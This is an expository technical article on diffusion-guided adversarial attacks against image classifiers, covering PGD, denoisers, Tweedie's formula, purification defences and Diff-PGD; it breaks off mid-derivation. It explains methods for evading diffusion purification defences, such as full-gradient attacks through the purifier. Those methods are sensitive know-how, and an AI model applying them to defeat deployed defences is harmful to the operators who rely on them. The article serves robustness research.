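# Adversarial attacks guided by diffusion models: formulations, noise schedules and convergence theory

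## Adversarial examples, diffusion models and denoisers

An adversarial attack changes an input to a machine-learning model so that the model makes a mistake. Most research on these attacks concerns image classifiers, where the attacker alters a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice but enough that the classifier returns the wrong label. A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. It does this with a denoiser, a network that estimates a clean image from a noisy one at a given noise level. Attacks guided by diffusion models use a pretrained denoiser during their search to move the altered image back towards realistic data while the attack pushes it towards a mistake.

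### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let f be the victim model, the classifier that the attacker wants to make fail. Let x be a clean image, y its correct label, and L(f(x), y) the classification loss, usually cross-entropy, which grows as the classifier puts less probability on y. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value and ε is the perturbation budget. An adversarial example is an image x + δ within the budget that f misclassifies. For pixel values from 0 to 1, typical budgets are 8/255 and 16/255, which allow changes of up to 8 or 16 of the 256 brightness levels. A targeted attack instead minimises the loss for a wrong label that the attacker chooses.

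Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula, in which the attacker maximises this loss over δ and the defender picks network weights that keep the maximum low. They used the per-pixel limit to approximate "looks the same to a person" and left better notions of similarity to future work. Diffusion-guided attacks are largely an attempt to provide a better notion of similarity.

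The standard way to attack the problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the update

x⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = Π[ x⁽ⁱ⁾ + η · sign ∇L(f(x⁽ⁱ⁾), y) ].

The superscript i counts attack iterations, while subscripts, used below, count diffusion steps. ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly the step size η. Π projects the result back into the allowed set, which for a per-pixel budget means clipping each pixel to within ε of its clean value and to the valid brightness range. The first iterate x⁽⁰⁾ is the clean image or a random point inside the budget. Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, ran PGD with ε = 16/255, η = 2/255 and ten iterations. With these settings,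 a pixel that starts at its clean value and moves in the same direction each time reaches its limit on the eighth step.

The loss is not concave in the pixels, so PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation within the budget, and the case for using it is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, even though the end points lay far apart. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

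PGD needs ∇L, and whether the attacker can compute it depends on their access to the victim model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim's architecture and weights and differentiates through them. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes gradients on a surrogate model, another network trained for the same task, and hopes the result also fools the victim. With query access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, and must estimate a gradient from them or search without one. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability under separate headings in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. In all these settings, a diffusion-guided attacker normally has a private copy of the diffusion model, so gradients through the denoiser remain available even when the victim is closed.

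### Adding noise and learning to remove it

A diffusion model rests on a forward process that destroys images in a controlled way. In the version of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, the process has T = 1000 steps. Each step shrinks the image slightly and adds Gaussian noise with a small variance vₜ, which rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02 for pixels scaled to run from −1 to 1. (The paper writes βₜ for these variances; β has another meaning here.) Sums of Gaussians are Gaussian, so one can jump straight to step t:

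uₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · z, with ᾱₜ = (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₜ),

where x₀ is the clean image and z is standard Gaussian noise.

The shrinking is a nuisance for attacks, whose budgets and distances are in units of the clean image. Dividing by √ᾱₜ removes it:

xₜ = uₜ / √ᾱₜ = x₀ + σₜ z, with σₜ² = (1 − ᾱₜ)/ᾱₜ.

The noise level σₜ is now the standard deviation of the noise added to an unscaled image. Permenter and Yuan (2023) use this notation throughout *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective*, but they write α for what Ho and colleagues call ᾱ. The conversion back to the old units is ᾱ = 1/(1 + σ²), and a network trained in those units takes xₜ/√(1 + σₜ²) as its input.

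On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, σ is 0.01 after the first step, about 0.34 after step 100 and about 157 after step 1000. An attack budget of 16/255 becomes 0.125 on the same −1 to 1 scale. After step 100, the noise on a typical pixel is therefore more than twice the largest change the attacker may make.

Training is simple. Draw a clean image, a random step t and a noise vector z, and adjust the network ẑ to reduce the squared error

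‖ẑ(x₀ + σₜ z, σₜ) − z‖².

The network predicts the noise as ẑ(x, σ), and subtracting σẑ from the noisy image x gives the estimate of the clean image, D(x, σ) = x − σ ẑ(x, σ). *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) shows that minimising the error in the noise also minimises the error in the clean image. In σ notation, D(xₜ, σₜ) − x₀ = σₜ(z − ẑ), so at any fixed noise level the two errors differ only by the factor σₜ.

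Even a perfect network would return the posterior mean, E[x₀ | xₜ], rather than x₀. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, and their average, weighted by how probable each is, has the smallest expected squared error. This average need not look like any real image. It is sharp at low noise, when the candidates are nearly identical, and becomes blurry at high noise because they differ widely.

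### Tweedie's formula

The posterior mean has a second description, and diffusion-guided attacks depend on it. Let p_σ be the probability density of images after adding noise of level σ. The gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log p_σ, is called the score, and it points towards more probable noisy images. Tweedie's formula, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states and proves in a slightly more general form, reads

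E[x₀ | x] = x + σ² ∇ log p_σ(x).

The proof starts from the density p_σ(x), which is an average of Gaussian bumps centred on the clean images. Differentiating a bump centred on x₀ multiplies it by (x₀ − x)/σ². Averaging these derivatives and dividing by p_σ(x) gives ∇ log p_σ(x) = (E[x₀ | x] − x)/σ², where E[x₀ | x] is the average over the clean images that could have produced x. Rearranging gives E[x₀ | x] = x + σ² ∇ log p_σ(x).

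Moving a noisy image up the gradient of the log density with a step of size σ² gives exactly the denoised image, and an ideal noise predictor equals −σ times this gradient, which is called the score. A denoiser trained only to clean up images can therefore be used to compute the score. An attacker who has the gradient of a classification loss can add it to the score because both are directions in pixel space.

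Differentiating Tweedie's formula once more shows what the ideal denoiser does to a small perturbation. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* gives the covariance of the plausible clean images as Cov[x₀ | x] = σ²I + σ⁴∇² log p_σ(x), so the Jacobian of the denoiser, the matrix of its derivatives, is Cov[x₀ | x]/σ². The denoiser passes on changes in directions along which plausible images vary and suppresses the rest. It may therefore keep a shift in the curve of a jawline but remove most pixel-level static. Permenter and Yuan treat denoising as approximate projection onto the data manifold, the low-dimensional set near which realistic images are supposed to lie.

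All this holds for the ideal denoiser. A trained denoiser only approximates it, and its estimates are least reliable in regions with few training samples, which an adversarial search may well reach.

### Two samplers

To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise at the largest σ and steps down the noise schedule, calling the denoiser at each level. Two samplers are relevant to the attacks.

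The sampler of Ho and colleagues, known as DDPM after their paper, is random. In σ notation, as Permenter and Yuan write it, a step is

xₜ₋₁ = xₜ + (σ′ − σₜ) ẑ(xₜ, σₜ) + √(σₜ₋₁² − σ′²) · w, with σ′ = σₜ₋₁²/σₜ,

where w is fresh Gaussian noise. The step removes more noise than it needs to, down to σ′, and then adds some back to arrive at σₜ₋₁.

Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, noticed that the training loss depends only on how noisy each xₜ is, and not on how the steps hang together. One trained network therefore serves a whole family of samplers, with the amount of fresh noise as a free setting. Setting it to zero gives the deterministic sampler DDIM:

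xₜ₋₁ = xₜ + (σₜ₋₁ − σₜ) ẑ(xₜ, σₜ).

Define the schedule step βₜ = 1 − σₜ₋₁/σₜ, the fraction by which the noise level falls. The DDIM update then becomes

xₜ₋₁ = (1 − βₜ) xₜ + βₜ D(xₜ, σₜ),

so each step moves the image a fraction βₜ of the way to the current clean estimate. The matching fraction for DDPM is 2βₜ − βₜ². If the noise level falls by 10 per cent, DDIM covers 10 per cent of the distance, while DDPM covers 19 per cent and then adds noise with standard deviation 0.44 σₜ₋₁.

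Attackers use two properties of DDIM. It can skip noise levels without retraining, and Song and colleagues report good samples 10 to 50 times faster than with DDPM. Its starting noise also fully determines the image for a given number of steps, and the main features stay similar when that number changes. DDPM's output varies from run to run, so an attack that goes through it has to optimise an average over random draws.

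### Diffuse-and-denoise, and purification

The reverse process can start from a partly noised image instead of pure noise. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) takes an existing picture, such as a crude painting in coloured strokes, adds noise up to an intermediate level, and runs the reverse process from there. Let R(x, K) denote the result of starting from x + σ_K z and taking K reverse steps. The noise obscures fine detail but leaves the coarse layout, and the denoiser fills in new detail that fits. Adding noise also makes a stroke painting or an adversarial image more like the images the network was trained on, which carry Gaussian noise of a known strength.

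K sets the starting noise, and Meng and colleagues found in experiments that outputs became more realistic but less faithful to the input as this noise grew. For stroke paintings, they settled on starting points between 30 and 60 per cent of the way along the process. They also proved that if the squared length of the score never exceeds a constant C, then with high probability the squared distance between input and output is at most a little over σ_K²(d + Cσ_K²), where d is the number of pixel values. This theorem limits the change to the input, but only measurements support the gain in realism.

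Diffuse-and-denoise soon became a defence. Purification means passing every input through a generative model before classifying it, in the hope that the model will wash out whatever an attacker added. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, did this with R(x, K) and named the method DiffPure. They proved that the distributions of clean and of adversarial images, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, draw steadily closer as noise accumulates. The same is true of photographs of cats and photographs of dogs, however, so the theorem alone gives no reason to expect the right label to survive. A second theorem bounds the distance from the purified image x̂ to the clean one. Rewritten in σ notation it is

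‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + σC₁ + ½ ln(1 + σ²) C₂,

with C₁ slightly above √(2d) and C₂ set by a cap on the score. The terms in σ explain why the noise must not be too strong. But the perturbation δ enters at full size, so the bound does not show that purification removes it.

The evidence that purification removes adversarial perturbations is experimental, and it depends heavily on what the attacker knows. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, Nie and colleagues reported that the purified classifier kept 70.64 per cent accuracy under an attack with a budget of 8/255 that used approximate gradients through the purifier. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed the gradients exactly and reduced accuracy to between 43 and 46 per cent. Purification still works well against attacks that ignore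 it, but it is much weaker than first reported against an attacker who differentiates through it.

### Why put a denoiser into the attack

Plain PGD does nothing to keep images realistic. The budget allows movement in as many directions as the image has pixel values, but realistic images vary along comparatively few of them, and nothing keeps a step that only increases the loss within those few. Xue and colleagues show PGD perturbations that look like high-frequency static and bear little relation to the picture's content. They also placed an off-the-shelf diffusion purifier in front of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. PGD images made against that classifier then succeeded only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 72 to 88 per cent for images from their own Diff-PGD, which takes its gradient through the denoiser.

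Xue and colleagues attribute the gap to realism, arguing that a purifier removes patterns foreign to natural images and leaves natural ones alone. That is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate this effect. Diff-PGD also optimises through the same kind of operation that the purifier performs, which may account for part of its advantage.

A second motive is transfer. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) argues that PGD drifts off the data manifold, where it exploits quirks of the surrogate model that other models do not share. If so, keeping the search near realistic images should make attacks more effective against unknown models.

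A denoiser can enter an attack in three places.

The attacker can put the denoiser inside the loss. The attacker still optimises the pixels but gives the classifier the denoised image, maximising L(f(R(x + δ, K)), y) under the usual budget. The budget limits how far x + δ can be from x, but the denoised image can end up further away.

The attacker runs the diffusion model's reverse process, from noise to image, and adds a small multiple of the attack gradient at each step. The perturbation builds up as the image forms, and later denoising steps smooth what was added earlier.

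An attacker can use a diffusion model as a map from latent variables to images. A latent variable is an internal noisy or compressed representation from which the model produces an image. With DDIM, this map is a fixed function G, so the attacker can search for a latent w that maximises L(f(G(w)), y), and every candidate is something the diffusion model would generate. Attacks of this type often drop the perturbation budget. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) calls the results unrestricted adversarial examples, meaning realistic new inputs that need not lie close to any particular original. Without an original to stay near, nothing in the objective preserves the true label. If the search turns a picture of a cat into a convincing picture of a dog, a classifier that labels it "dog" is correct.

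## When denoising acts as projection onto the data manifold

An attacker who uses a denoiser wants it to act as a projection, moving the altered image to the nearest realistic one. Denoisers trained on Gaussian noise approximate this projection under conditions that several groups have worked out, but an attack can easily break those conditions.

### Why random noise points off the manifold

Let n be the number of pixel values in an image (the bounds for SDEdit and DiffPure call it d). Suppose the data manifold M is a smooth surface of dimension m, where m is much smaller than n. At a clean image x₀ on M, the n directions split into m tangent directions, which run along the surface, and n − m perpendicular ones, which lead off it. Gaussian noise has the same variance σ² in every direction, so its squared length is about mσ² along the surface and (n − m)σ² off it.

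A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so n = 3072. If the manifold's dimension m were 30, for illustration, the tangent part would hold about 1 per cent of the noise's squared length, so its length would be about 10 per cent of the noise's length. Nearly all the noise would then be perpendicular to the manifold, and removing it would be nearly the same as projecting back onto the manifold.

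Projecting a noisy image onto M recovers the original image x₀ only if the noise has not moved it too far. The limit is the reach τ, the distance from M within which the nearest point on M is unique. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, because its centre is equally far from every point on it. Federer proved that x₀ remains the nearest point on M after a move from x₀ of less than τ in a direction perpendicular to M.

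Permenter and Yuan build their small-noise result on this theorem. They split the noise into its perpendicular and tangent parts. Projection undoes the perpendicular part exactly. The tangent part shifts the nearest point, but within a distance h of M, projection stretches distances by at most τ/(τ − h), so the shift is at most about σ√m times that factor. The noisy image lies about σ√n from M. If n is much larger than m and √n·σ stays below the reach, then with high probability

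‖proj(x₀ + σz) − x₀‖ ≲ √(m/n) · dist(x₀ + σz),

where proj(x) is the nearest point on M and dist(x) the distance to it. With m = 30, projecting a noisy CIFAR-10 image misses the clean one by roughly a tenth of the distance covered.

This inequality compares the projection with the clean image, whereas an ideal denoiser D returns the posterior mean. The gap is easy to close. The posterior mean is the best guess of x₀ in mean square, so the errors add up as in Pythagoras' theorem:

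E‖proj(x) − x₀‖² = E‖proj(x) − D(x, σ)‖² + E‖D(x, σ) − x₀‖².

The denoised image is therefore at least as close to the projection, in root mean square distance, as the clean image is. This guarantee averages over noisy images, so it may not hold for a particular noisy image x.

The condition on the reach is demanding. After step 100 of the schedule of Ho and colleagues, σ is about 0.34 for pixels between −1 and 1, so √n·σ is about 19 on CIFAR-10. The largest possible distance between two images with pixels in that range is about 111. A single tight bend, or two parts of the manifold that pass close to each other, can limit the reach of the whole manifold, and the theory does not guarantee that the reach for real photographs exceeds 19.

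### The relative-error model

To analyse samplers without fixing the shape of M, Permenter and Yuan turn approximate projection into a definition. A denoiser is an approximate projection with parameters r and ν if, for every x with a unique nearest point,

‖D(x, σ) − proj(x)‖ ≤ r · dist(x) whenever dist(x)/ν ≤ √n·σ ≤ ν · dist(x),

with 0 ≤ r < 1 and ν ≥ 1. The relative projection error r measures the miss as a fraction of the distance to be covered. With r = 0.1, one application of the denoiser removes at least 90 per cent of the distance to the manifold.

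The second inequality concerns the noise level σ, which the denoiser takes as an input. Noise of level σ has length about √n·σ, so √n·σ should match the image's actual distance from M, up to a factor ν. The denoiser corrects too much when σ is too large and too little when σ is too small.

The gradient of ½ dist(x)² is x − proj(x), and the denoiser's estimate of the noise is σẑ = x − D(x, σ). The inequality in the definition therefore means that σẑ estimates this gradient with an error of at most r times the gradient's length. Optimisation theory has long covered gradient errors of this kind, so later convergence theorems and rules for "admissible" noise schedules could start from this bound.

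At very high noise the model holds almost for free. Let diam(M) be the largest distance between two points of M, and suppose D returns some weighted average of the data, as the ideal denoiser does. If √n·σ ≤ ν · dist(x), then

‖D(x, σ) − proj(x)‖ ≤ ν · diam(M)/(√n·σ) · dist(x).

The proof takes one line because any two points in the convex hull of M are at most diam(M) apart. The relative error is small once √n·σ is much larger than the diameter. Permenter and Yuan put the starting value of √n·σ at 50 to 100 times the diameter for most models in use. In the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the largest σ is about 157 and the diameter is at most 2√n, so the ratio is at least 78, which is consistent with this range.

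This large-noise result is of little use to an attacker. From far enough away, all the images lie in nearly the same direction, so moving toward their average works as well as moving toward the nearest one. But the denoised image can still be a blurry average, as far from the true projection as the diameter of the data set.

That leaves the middle range, where √n·σ lies between the reach and the diameter. For a finite data set the ideal denoiser is an explicit average, in which an image x₀ has weight proportional to exp(−‖x − x₀‖²/2σ²). Images much farther away than the nearest one hardly count. Permenter and Yuan prove that the error is at most r · dist(x) plus the spread of those images whose distance from x is within a factor α of the smallest, where

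α = 1 + (2ν²/n)(1/e + log(number of images/r)).

For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with r = 0.1 and ν = 2, this gives α = 1.035, so only training images at most 3.5 per cent farther from x than the nearest one can make the projection inaccurate. If x lies exactly between two images, both fall within this margin and the bound becomes useless. They measured the ideal denoiser's error along 10,000 DDIM sampling runs on CIFAR-10, found r at or below 0.1 throughout, and took ν = 2 as a conservative estimate.

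Those numbers are encouraging, but they come from an easy case. Projecting onto a finite training set means returning the nearest training image, which is memorisation, and a useful diffusion model does not simply memorise. The sampling runs also had no attack gradient, which could push samples towards difficult points.

### Exact answers for particular shapes

The relative-error model takes r as given. *Denoising as Projection* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the error from the shape of the data, assuming an ideal denoiser.

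For Gaussian data on a flat subspace, the denoiser has an exact formula. It removes the component perpendicular to the subspace. Along a principal direction in which the data has variance s², it multiplies the coordinate, measured from the mean, by s²/(s² + σ²).

If the data lie on the horizontal axis of the plane with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ = 0.5, the denoiser multiplies the horizontal coordinate by 1/1.25 = 0.8 and sends the point (2, 1) to (1.6, 0). The true projection is (2, 0). The denoiser correctly removes the perpendicular part, but it also moves the point a fifth of the way towards the mean along the axis, because 2 is an unlikely value and some of the displacement along the axis was probably noise too. Zhang and colleagues show that the output minimises the squared distance to the input plus σ² times a penalty for improbable points. Here that means minimising (2 − z)² + 0.25z²,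 which gives z = 1.6.

The miss is 0.4 and the distance to the axis is 1, so r = 0.4. At (20, 1) the denoiser returns (16, 0), and the miss of 4 is four times the distance to the axis, so no r below 1 covers such points. Few data lie 20 standard deviations out, but an unconstrained search can still go there. Lowering the noise quickly reduces the miss. At σ = 0.1, the denoiser maps (2, 1) to (1.98, 0), a miss of only 0.02.

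For compact convex sets, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound that is looser but holds for every x and every σ: ‖D(x, σ) − proj(x)‖ ≤ Cσ, where C depends only on the set's dimension and how unevenly the data fill it. The error can reach order σ because of the set's edges. If the data are spread evenly over the segment from −1 to 1, an input at the endpoint 1 could have come only from points to its left. The denoiser returns their weighted average, about 1 − 0.8σ, while the projection is 1.

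Image manifolds are presumably curved, and on a curved manifold the guarantee holds only locally. Zhang and colleagues bound the error by Cσ|log σ| when M is a compact, twice differentiable surface without edges and the data density is bounded above and away from zero. The bound requires σ to be small enough and x to lie within a fixed distance of M, and this distance is smaller for more sharply curved surfaces. Kharitenko, Shen and colleagues (2025) had proved a weaker rate, σ|log σ|³, under stronger smoothness assumptions in *Landing with the Score*.

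*Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) sharpens the rate to σ² for smooth manifolds whose density has four derivatives. It splits the score at small noise into −(x − proj(x))/σ², which grows without limit as σ shrinks, and density and curvature terms that stay bounded. Tweedie's formula multiplies the score by σ² and adds x, so the large term and x combine to give proj(x), and the bounded terms shrink to order σ². *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026) finds the same split for data on a subspace, where the part of the score orthogonal to the subspace grows without limit and the rest lies within it.

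Without constants, the three rates at σ = 0.01 are 0.98 for σ|log σ|³, 0.046 for σ|log σ| and 0.0001 for σ². The constants depend on the unknown manifold, so none of these theorems gives an error bar for a real photograph. They do prove that an ideal denoiser converges to the projection as the noise level falls, provided the input stays near M.

### The Jacobian and attack gradients

When an attacker differentiates a loss through the denoiser, the gradient also depends on the denoiser's Jacobian J, which for an ideal denoiser is the posterior covariance divided by σ².

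The denoiser's output D(x, σ) is the average of the clean images x₀ with posterior weights w(x₀) proportional to p(x₀) exp(−‖x − x₀‖²/2σ²), where p is the density of clean images. Differentiating the logarithm of the exponential factor with respect to x gives (x₀ − x)/σ². The weights must still sum to one, which subtracts the average of this quantity, (D − x)/σ². Each weight therefore changes at the rate

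∇w(x₀) = w(x₀) · (x₀ − D)/σ².

Multiplying by x₀ and averaging gives

J = E[x₀(x₀ − D)ᵀ | x]/σ² = Cov[x₀ | x]/σ²,

because D is itself the average of x₀. A covariance matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so the same holds for the Jacobian of an ideal denoiser.

In the example with data on the horizontal axis, the posterior variance is 0.2 along the axis and 0 perpendicular to it. Dividing by σ² = 0.25 gives the denoiser's Jacobian J, which has 0.8 and 0 on its diagonal. Suppose the attack loss has gradient (3, 4) at the denoised point. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the input is Jᵀ(3, 4) = (2.4, 0), so the vertical component, which was larger and pointed off the data, is removed.

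On a curved manifold, denoising leaves a little of the gradient's perpendicular part. The clean images that could have produced x spread over a distance of about σ along the surface. A surface with reach τ bends away from its tangent plane by at most about a²/(2τ) over a distance a, so the perpendicular spread is of order σ²/τ and the perpendicular variance is of order σ⁴/τ². Dividing by σ² gives responses of order 1 along the manifold and (σ/τ)² across it. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) proves these rates. When the noise level is a tenth of the reach, perpendicular gradient components shrink to around 1 per cent of their original size. If √n·σ is below the reach, as in the small-noise result above, they shrink to the order of 1/n.

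Kharitenko and colleagues prove that J approaches the derivative of the projection at rate σ|log σ|³, the same rate at which the denoiser approaches the projection. At a point on M, that derivative keeps the tangential part of a vector and removes the rest. *Diffusion-Based Posterior Sampling* (2026) reaches the same limit in a study of image restoration. Off the manifold, curvature also rescales the tangential part, by a factor given in *Is your uncertainty map wrong, or is its target?* (2026). For a circle of radius 1, the factor is one over the distance from the centre. It halves a tangential perturbation at distance 2 and doubles one at distance 0.5, so the denoiser can magnify perturbations as well as shrink them.

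### What trained denoisers learn of the manifold

The discussion so far assumes ideal denoisers, but recent theory suggests that the projection is the easiest part for a network to learn. By Tweedie's formula, an error of size e in the score becomes an error of σ²e in the denoised image. At σ = 0.1, a score error of 10 changes the result by 0.1. The same error would overwhelm the density information, which is in the bounded part of the score. *When Scores Learn Geometry* (2025) derives separate error rates for recovering the manifold and the density on it. *Intrinsic Wasserstein Rates for Score-Based Generative Models on Smooth Manifolds* (2026) reviews this line of work and concludes that samples can concentrate near the manifold even when score errors are far too large to recover the distribution.

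*Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Shen, Hsieh and He, 2026) shows that a score coarsely trained on N samples from a manifold M with b derivatives recovers the projection onto M with an error of order N^(−b/2m), up to logarithms, at every point within a fixed distance of M. The result holds even if the density is not continuous.

Two things weaken this result as support for attacks. The theorem allows only scores of the form −∇g/σ², where g satisfies ‖∇g‖² = 2g and some further conditions. These conditions force g to be half the squared distance to some smooth manifold near the data. Every candidate therefore already projects onto a manifold, and training only has to find the right one. The rate is also slow in realistic dimensions. With 50,000 images, m = 30 and b = 6, N^(−b/2m) is 0.34.

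In training experiments that are closer to practice, Shen and colleagues tracked the angle between the learned score and the direction of projection onto the data manifold. The two aligned early, well before the model began to reproduce its training images. Huang and colleagues build this order into the training procedure. They first train a two-layer network at one low noise level, then freeze it and fit the rest of the score. They prove that the two-layer network converges to the ideal denoiser in the limit of infinite width.

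A denoiser can learn accurate outputs without learning accurate derivatives. Hen, Tirer and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian-Aware Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems*, examined a widely used denoiser for 256 × 256 ImageNet photographs. Its Jacobian was far from symmetric and had negative eigenvalues, which no covariance matrix can have. A small network trained on a mixture of Gaussians, where the exact Jacobian is known, had the same faults. Hen and colleagues attribute them to finite data and to a training loss that fits the denoiser's values but not its derivatives. When the input changes slightly along an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue, the output changes in the opposite direction.

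*On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (Graikos, Jojic and Samaras, 2026) compares three ImageNet models that work in the same compressed latent space, using the ten largest Jacobian eigenvalues for 100 noisy images at each noise level. Models that generated better images had larger eigenvalues, although their denoising errors were nearly indistinguishable. Two denoisers with similar denoising errors may therefore give an attacker quite different gradients.

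### Where the picture fails

Beyond the reach, the nearest point may no longer be unique, and when there are several, the denoiser averages over them. For data spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, an ideal denoiser leaves the centre where it is. A point at distance 0.1 from the centre has a unique nearest point on the circle, but with σ = 0.5 the denoiser moves it out only to distance 0.2.

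Averaging between separate modes, or clusters of data, can also make the denoiser differ from the projection, even without curvature. Suppose the data consist of two equally likely points, −1 and 1. The ideal denoiser is then D(x, σ) = tanh(x/σ²). With σ = 0.5, an input of 0.1 gives 0.38, while its projection is 1. At the midpoint the posterior variance is 1, so the Jacobian is 1/0.25 = 4, and the denoiser magnifies small changes fourfold. Graikos and colleagues found a related problem in a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, where a standard trained model left some samples between the modes. Training that encouraged larger Jacobian eigenvalues left fewer samples there. The magnified direction is risky for an attacker because it leads from one cluster towards the other. If the clusters are different classes, following the gradient may change what the picture shows.

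Learned error is harder to control in an attack than in ordinary sampling because the search may settle where the denoiser is inaccurate. Kharitenko and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the learned denoiser and its Jacobian are accurate at every point near M, an assumption they call rather strong. Zhang and colleagues need only the denoiser's values to be accurate, and only at the points their algorithm visits, where the learned error adds to the projection error. Their requirement is milder, but a low training loss does not guarantee it either. Kharitenko and colleagues add that a pretrained diffusion model's output spreads over essentially the whole pixel space, so samples can drift far from realistic data when an external objective dominates.

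The most fundamental mismatch is in the perturbation. The argument for projection assumes noise with no preferred direction, which therefore falls mostly off the manifold. An adversarial perturbation is found by search, so it can lie along the manifold as far as the budget allows. Its length may also differ from what the noise level implies.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moved attacked images further from the clean originals. They attacked CIFAR-10 images using PGD with a budget of 8/255, which left the images at a Euclidean distance of 1.08 from the originals, for pixels between 0 and 1. Purification increased that distance to 3.64 with DDPM and 2.81 with DDIM. Structural similarity, a measure of perceived likeness that equals 1 for identical images, fell from 0.965 to 0.796 with DDPM.

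The noise level may be part of the reason. A perturbation of length 1.08 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to σ of about 0.04 on the −1 to 1 scale, while σ after step 100 is 0.34. A purifier starting there is set to remove noise about nine times as strong as the perturbation, so it also removes real content, like the denoiser that turned 2 into 1.6. The random draws matter even more. Liu and Wei passed points within a radius of 1.0 of a clean image through the purifier. The outputs spread to a radius of 3.28 when each point received fresh noise, but shrank to 0.24 when all points received the same noise.

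Only the fixed-noise result agrees with the Jacobian. Nearby inputs do end up closer together, though around a point that may be far from the clean image. This compression is weak protection. Liu and Wei cite an evaluation in which accuracy under attack dropped to 16.8 per cent once the attacker controlled the purifier's randomness. According to their analysis, the compression acts mainly off the manifold, and perturbations along the manifold largely survive. An attacker who can differentiate through the denoiser can search for these surviving perturbations.

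## Putting the denoiser inside the attack loss

Diff-PGD, which Xue and colleagues introduced in 2023, searches for such perturbations by changing one thing in PGD: the classifier receives the denoised image instead of the perturbed one. The attacker still adjusts the pixels of x + δ within the budget, but now solves

maximise E[ L(f(R(x + δ, K)), y) ] over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where R(x + δ, K) is the result of diffuse-and-denoise from step K and E averages over the noise that R adds. The paper's own formula leaves out the average. Its algorithm draws fresh noise at every iteration, so it follows the average one sample at a time, a shortcut that later turned out to weaken the attack considerably.

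### One iteration

Starting from the current image x⁽ⁱ⁾, an iteration of Diff-PGD goes as follows.

1. Draw Gaussian noise z and form the noisy image x⁽ⁱ⁾ + σ_K z.
2. Run the reverse process from there to get the denoised image x̂⁽ⁱ⁾ = R(x⁽ⁱ⁾, K).
3. Classify x̂⁽ⁱ⁾ and compute the loss L(f(x̂⁽ⁱ⁾), y).
4. Differentiate the loss back through the classifier and every denoising step, to find how it depends on the pixels of x⁽ⁱ⁾.
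5. Move each pixel of x⁽ⁱ⁾ by η in the direction given by the sign of its gradient.
6. Clip each pixel to within ε of its clean value.

Compared with PGD, the first two steps are new and the fourth needs much more computation and memory. To save memory, Xue and colleagues used DDIM to reduce the 1000 noise levels to 50 and ran only three reverse steps in their main experiments. This means starting near step 60 of the full schedule, where σ is about 0.2 on the −1 to 1 scale. The attack budget on the same scale is 0.125.

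In the earlier example with data on the horizontal axis, the denoiser turned an attack gradient of (3, 4) into (2.4, 0). If the clean image is (2, 0) and the step size is 0.1, plain PGD moves to (2.1, 0.1) and Diff-PGD moves to (2.1, 0), since the denoiser removes any vertical change.

### Two outputs

After n iterations, the attacker has the perturbed image x⁽ⁿ⁾. Diffusing and denoising it once more gives a second output, x̂⁽ⁿ⁾ = R(x⁽ⁿ⁾, K). Xue and colleagues describe the denoised image as realistic and adversarial, and the perturbed one as noisier but harder for a purifier to clean.

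The budget limits only the perturbed image, not the denoised output. In the example, the denoiser multiplies the horizontal coordinate by 0.8. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the attack stops at (2.1, 0). Averaged over the added noise, the denoised output is (1.68, 0), which is 0.32 from the clean image and more than three times the budget. Most of this change is not due to the attack, since denoising the clean image would have moved it by 0.4. The distance bound of Meng and colleagues for SDEdit does not guarantee that the output stays within the budget either. It allows a root-mean-square change of slightly more than σ_K per pixel, which at σ_K = 0.2 exceeds the budget of 0.125.

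So PGD images and denoised Diff-PGD images compared "at ε = 16/255" are not subject to the same limit. The perturbed image x⁽ⁿ⁾, on the other hand, may not fool a classifier that sees it directly, because the attack optimises only the classifier's output on the denoised image.

### Why the denoiser is not a projection step

The name Diff-PGD invites a misreading. In PGD, projection comes after the gradient step, and its output is the next iterate. The corresponding use of a denoiser would be

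x⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = R( x⁽ⁱ⁾ + η · sign ∇L(f(x⁽ⁱ⁾), y), K ),

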